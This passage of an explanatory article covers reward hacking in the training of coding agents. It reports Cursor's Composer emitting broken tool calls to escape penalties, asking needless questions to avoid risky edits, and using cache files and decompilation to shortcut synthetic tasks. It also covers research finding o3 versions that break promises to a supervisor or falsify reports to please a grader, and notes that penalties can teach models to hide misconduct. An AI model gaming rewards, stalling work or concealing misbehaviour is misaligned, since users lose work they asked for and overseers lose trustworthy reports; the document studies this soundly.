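Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. A small penalty may not be enough. In the example, a broken call with a penalty of 0.5 would still score better than trying the hard task (−0.5 against −0.6). If the penalty is as large as the one for failure, a broken call has no advantage at any level of difficulty.

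Discarding other kinds of example may create a similar loophole. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a study in which the model's outputs grew too quickly after researchers excluded attempts that exceeded the length limit from training. A failing attempt that ran past the limit would presumably go unpenalized. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from excluding these attempts, and kept them in.

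*Arctic-SWE*, Snowflake's October 2026 post about training coding agents, describes software that responded to a malformed call with a hint and let the attempt continue. If the agent then succeeded, the malformed call was rewarded too. Snowflake changed the software so that the first invalid call ended the attempt with a reward of 0.

Training improved steadily at first, then began to collapse as format problems appeared. The check examined each call only after a parser had read it, and parsers repair many malformed calls. When Snowflake put 13 deliberately malformed calls through four public training frameworks, most of the calls still ran. Checking the model's raw output as well stopped the collapse.

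### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The reward did not properly penalize needless questions, which leave the user waiting with the work undone. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

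Cursor can't penalise every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. The reward should make asking worthwhile only up to a point. In the Tab example, that point is a 25% chance of acceptance, above which showing the suggestion has a higher expected reward than withholding it. In Composer, a quirk in the reward meant that asking never stopped being worthwhile.

Cursor doesn't say what the quirk was, but an average over only the edits the model makes would behave this way. Suppose three edits have a 90%, 70% and 50% chance of satisfying the user, for an average of 70%. If the model replaces the weakest edit with a question, the average rises to 80%. If it also replaces the next weakest, the average rises to 90%, but the user has two unanswered requests.

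Cursor noticed the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Cursor gives no further details, so other developers can't reproduce the fix. In a more extreme form of the same failure, agents trained with rule-checked penalties stopped acting altogether.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time exploiting its reward in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object, so that each attempt becomes a bug report. But an objection corrects the model only if it changes the reward, and in both of these failures the reward left out something that mattered to users. People noticed the problem with the model's questions by watching the rate of editing, and further training on the same reward would have made it worse.

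Cursor's technical report describes a similar routine for simulated training. The company penalised specific bad habits, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, and occasionally added rewards when new habits appeared. At one point the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used only the terminal. Separate tests measured how it handled ambiguous requests and whether it edited code when the user had only asked a question. A developer needs both tests because correcting a model for asking unnecessary questions can lead it to make edits the user didn't want.

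### A hint at the turn that went wrong

A reward for a whole attempt is a poor way to correct one tool call. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, receives the message "Tool not found" and continues with valid calls. One error among hundreds of calls has very little effect on the final reward.

Suppose a success scores 1, a bad call subtracts 0.01, and four of eight attempts succeed. One of the successful attempts contains a bad call, so it scores 0.99. The group's average is about 0.50, which gives that attempt an advantage of +0.49, compared with +0.50 for the other successes. If every action in the attempt gets the same advantage, training makes the bad call more likely.

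A larger penalty doesn't solve this. If the penalty for the bad call were 1, the attempt would score 0 against an average of 0.375, and training would make hundreds of valid calls less probable along with the bad one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can have a similar effect even with the small penalty. If all eight attempts succeed and one contains the bad call, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. Cursor left out this division when it trained Composer 2 because dividing magnifies small differences between equally correct attempts.

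For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a correction that applies only to the turn with the mistake. It inserts a short hint into that turn. For example, if the model tried to call a tool that isn't available, the hint lists the available tools, which makes the model less likely to call the unavailable tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Self-distillation on that turn then trains the model to respond this way without the hint. Cursor combines this with the ordinary reward for the whole attempt. It also used such hints to correct coding style and how the model communicates with users.

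The post doesn't report the hints' effect separately. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and made other changes, so the model's overall improvement is weak evidence that any one change helped.

Better evidence comes from academic tests of similar methods on much smaller models. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, had a model with 4 billion parameters read its own failed attempts, choose up to three turns that had contributed to the failure, and write a correction for each. The table gives average success rates in per cent on BFCL v3, a test of calling functions over several turns, and AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps:

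| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.94 | 5.98 |
| GRPO | 31.56 | 7.49 |
| SDPO, over the whole failed attempt | 30.78 | 9.74 |
| Hints at the chosen turns | 41.88 | 18.46 |

Yeo and colleagues also compared two places to insert feedback, without any training. On BFCL v3, inserting it at the start of a new attempt raised the success rate by 2.68 points. Replaying the failed attempt up to the mistake and inserting the same feedback there raised the rate by 8.67 points.

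The content of the hint matters too. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-service agent that invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, then searched for that name. The search returned only an error saying that the user could not be found. When this error was the feedback, most of the correction to the call applied to the invented name, but when the feedback was a written diagnosis of the mistake, it applied to the decision to search.

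This was typical of turns where the agent chose the wrong tool. The tool's name received 2.2% of the training signal with the computer's reply alone and 37.6% with a diagnosis. In Cursor's example, the error message already identifies the wrong choice, so a list of tools is probably enough. When a mistake only causes trouble several turns later, something has to trace the trouble back to it.

Giving the teacher more information can make the model worse. When Liu and colleagues showed the teacher a complete successful attempt at every turn, the smaller of their two models fell from 27.2% to 22.5% on the customer-service tasks. They attribute this to the teacher rewarding the model for copying the demonstration even where the copied action didn't fit. With short diagnoses instead, the model reached 34.9%, slightly above GRPO's 33.2%, using one-eighth as many attempts. The method worked even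 though about a third of the diagnoses in a sample of 75 were wrong or useless.

### Learning to please the grader

Composer also exploited its rewards in simulated training. Cursor made some of the synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code's definition. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed.

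Ordinary updates would make the broken calls more common even in a model with no information about how its training worked. The calls therefore don't require Composer to have "figured out" how to escape a negative reward, as Jackson and colleagues write that it did. But a model could also learn to reason about what the grader rewards, which would affect its behaviour far beyond tool calls.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

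Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement. A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. If the prompt sets up a conflict between the two, the model may recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the model about the conflict by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.

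They trained two copies of each version. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could finish its coding task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often they broke the promise:

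| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented EU law. The preferences changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other, which makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better. But the increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main tests, and all the versions came from a single training run.

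Training a model to cheat can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another group had trained to exploit their rewards. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The researchers did not test Composer, so it isn't known whether its broken calls and needless questions were narrow habits or part of a broader tendency to please the grader.

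Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a reward-seeking model believes the grader rewards. A penalty for broken calls would reduce their number whether or not the model is reward-seeking, so the developer can't tell from the lower number which kind of model they have. Other researchers have found that penalising the misconduct a detector catches can teach a model to hide it.
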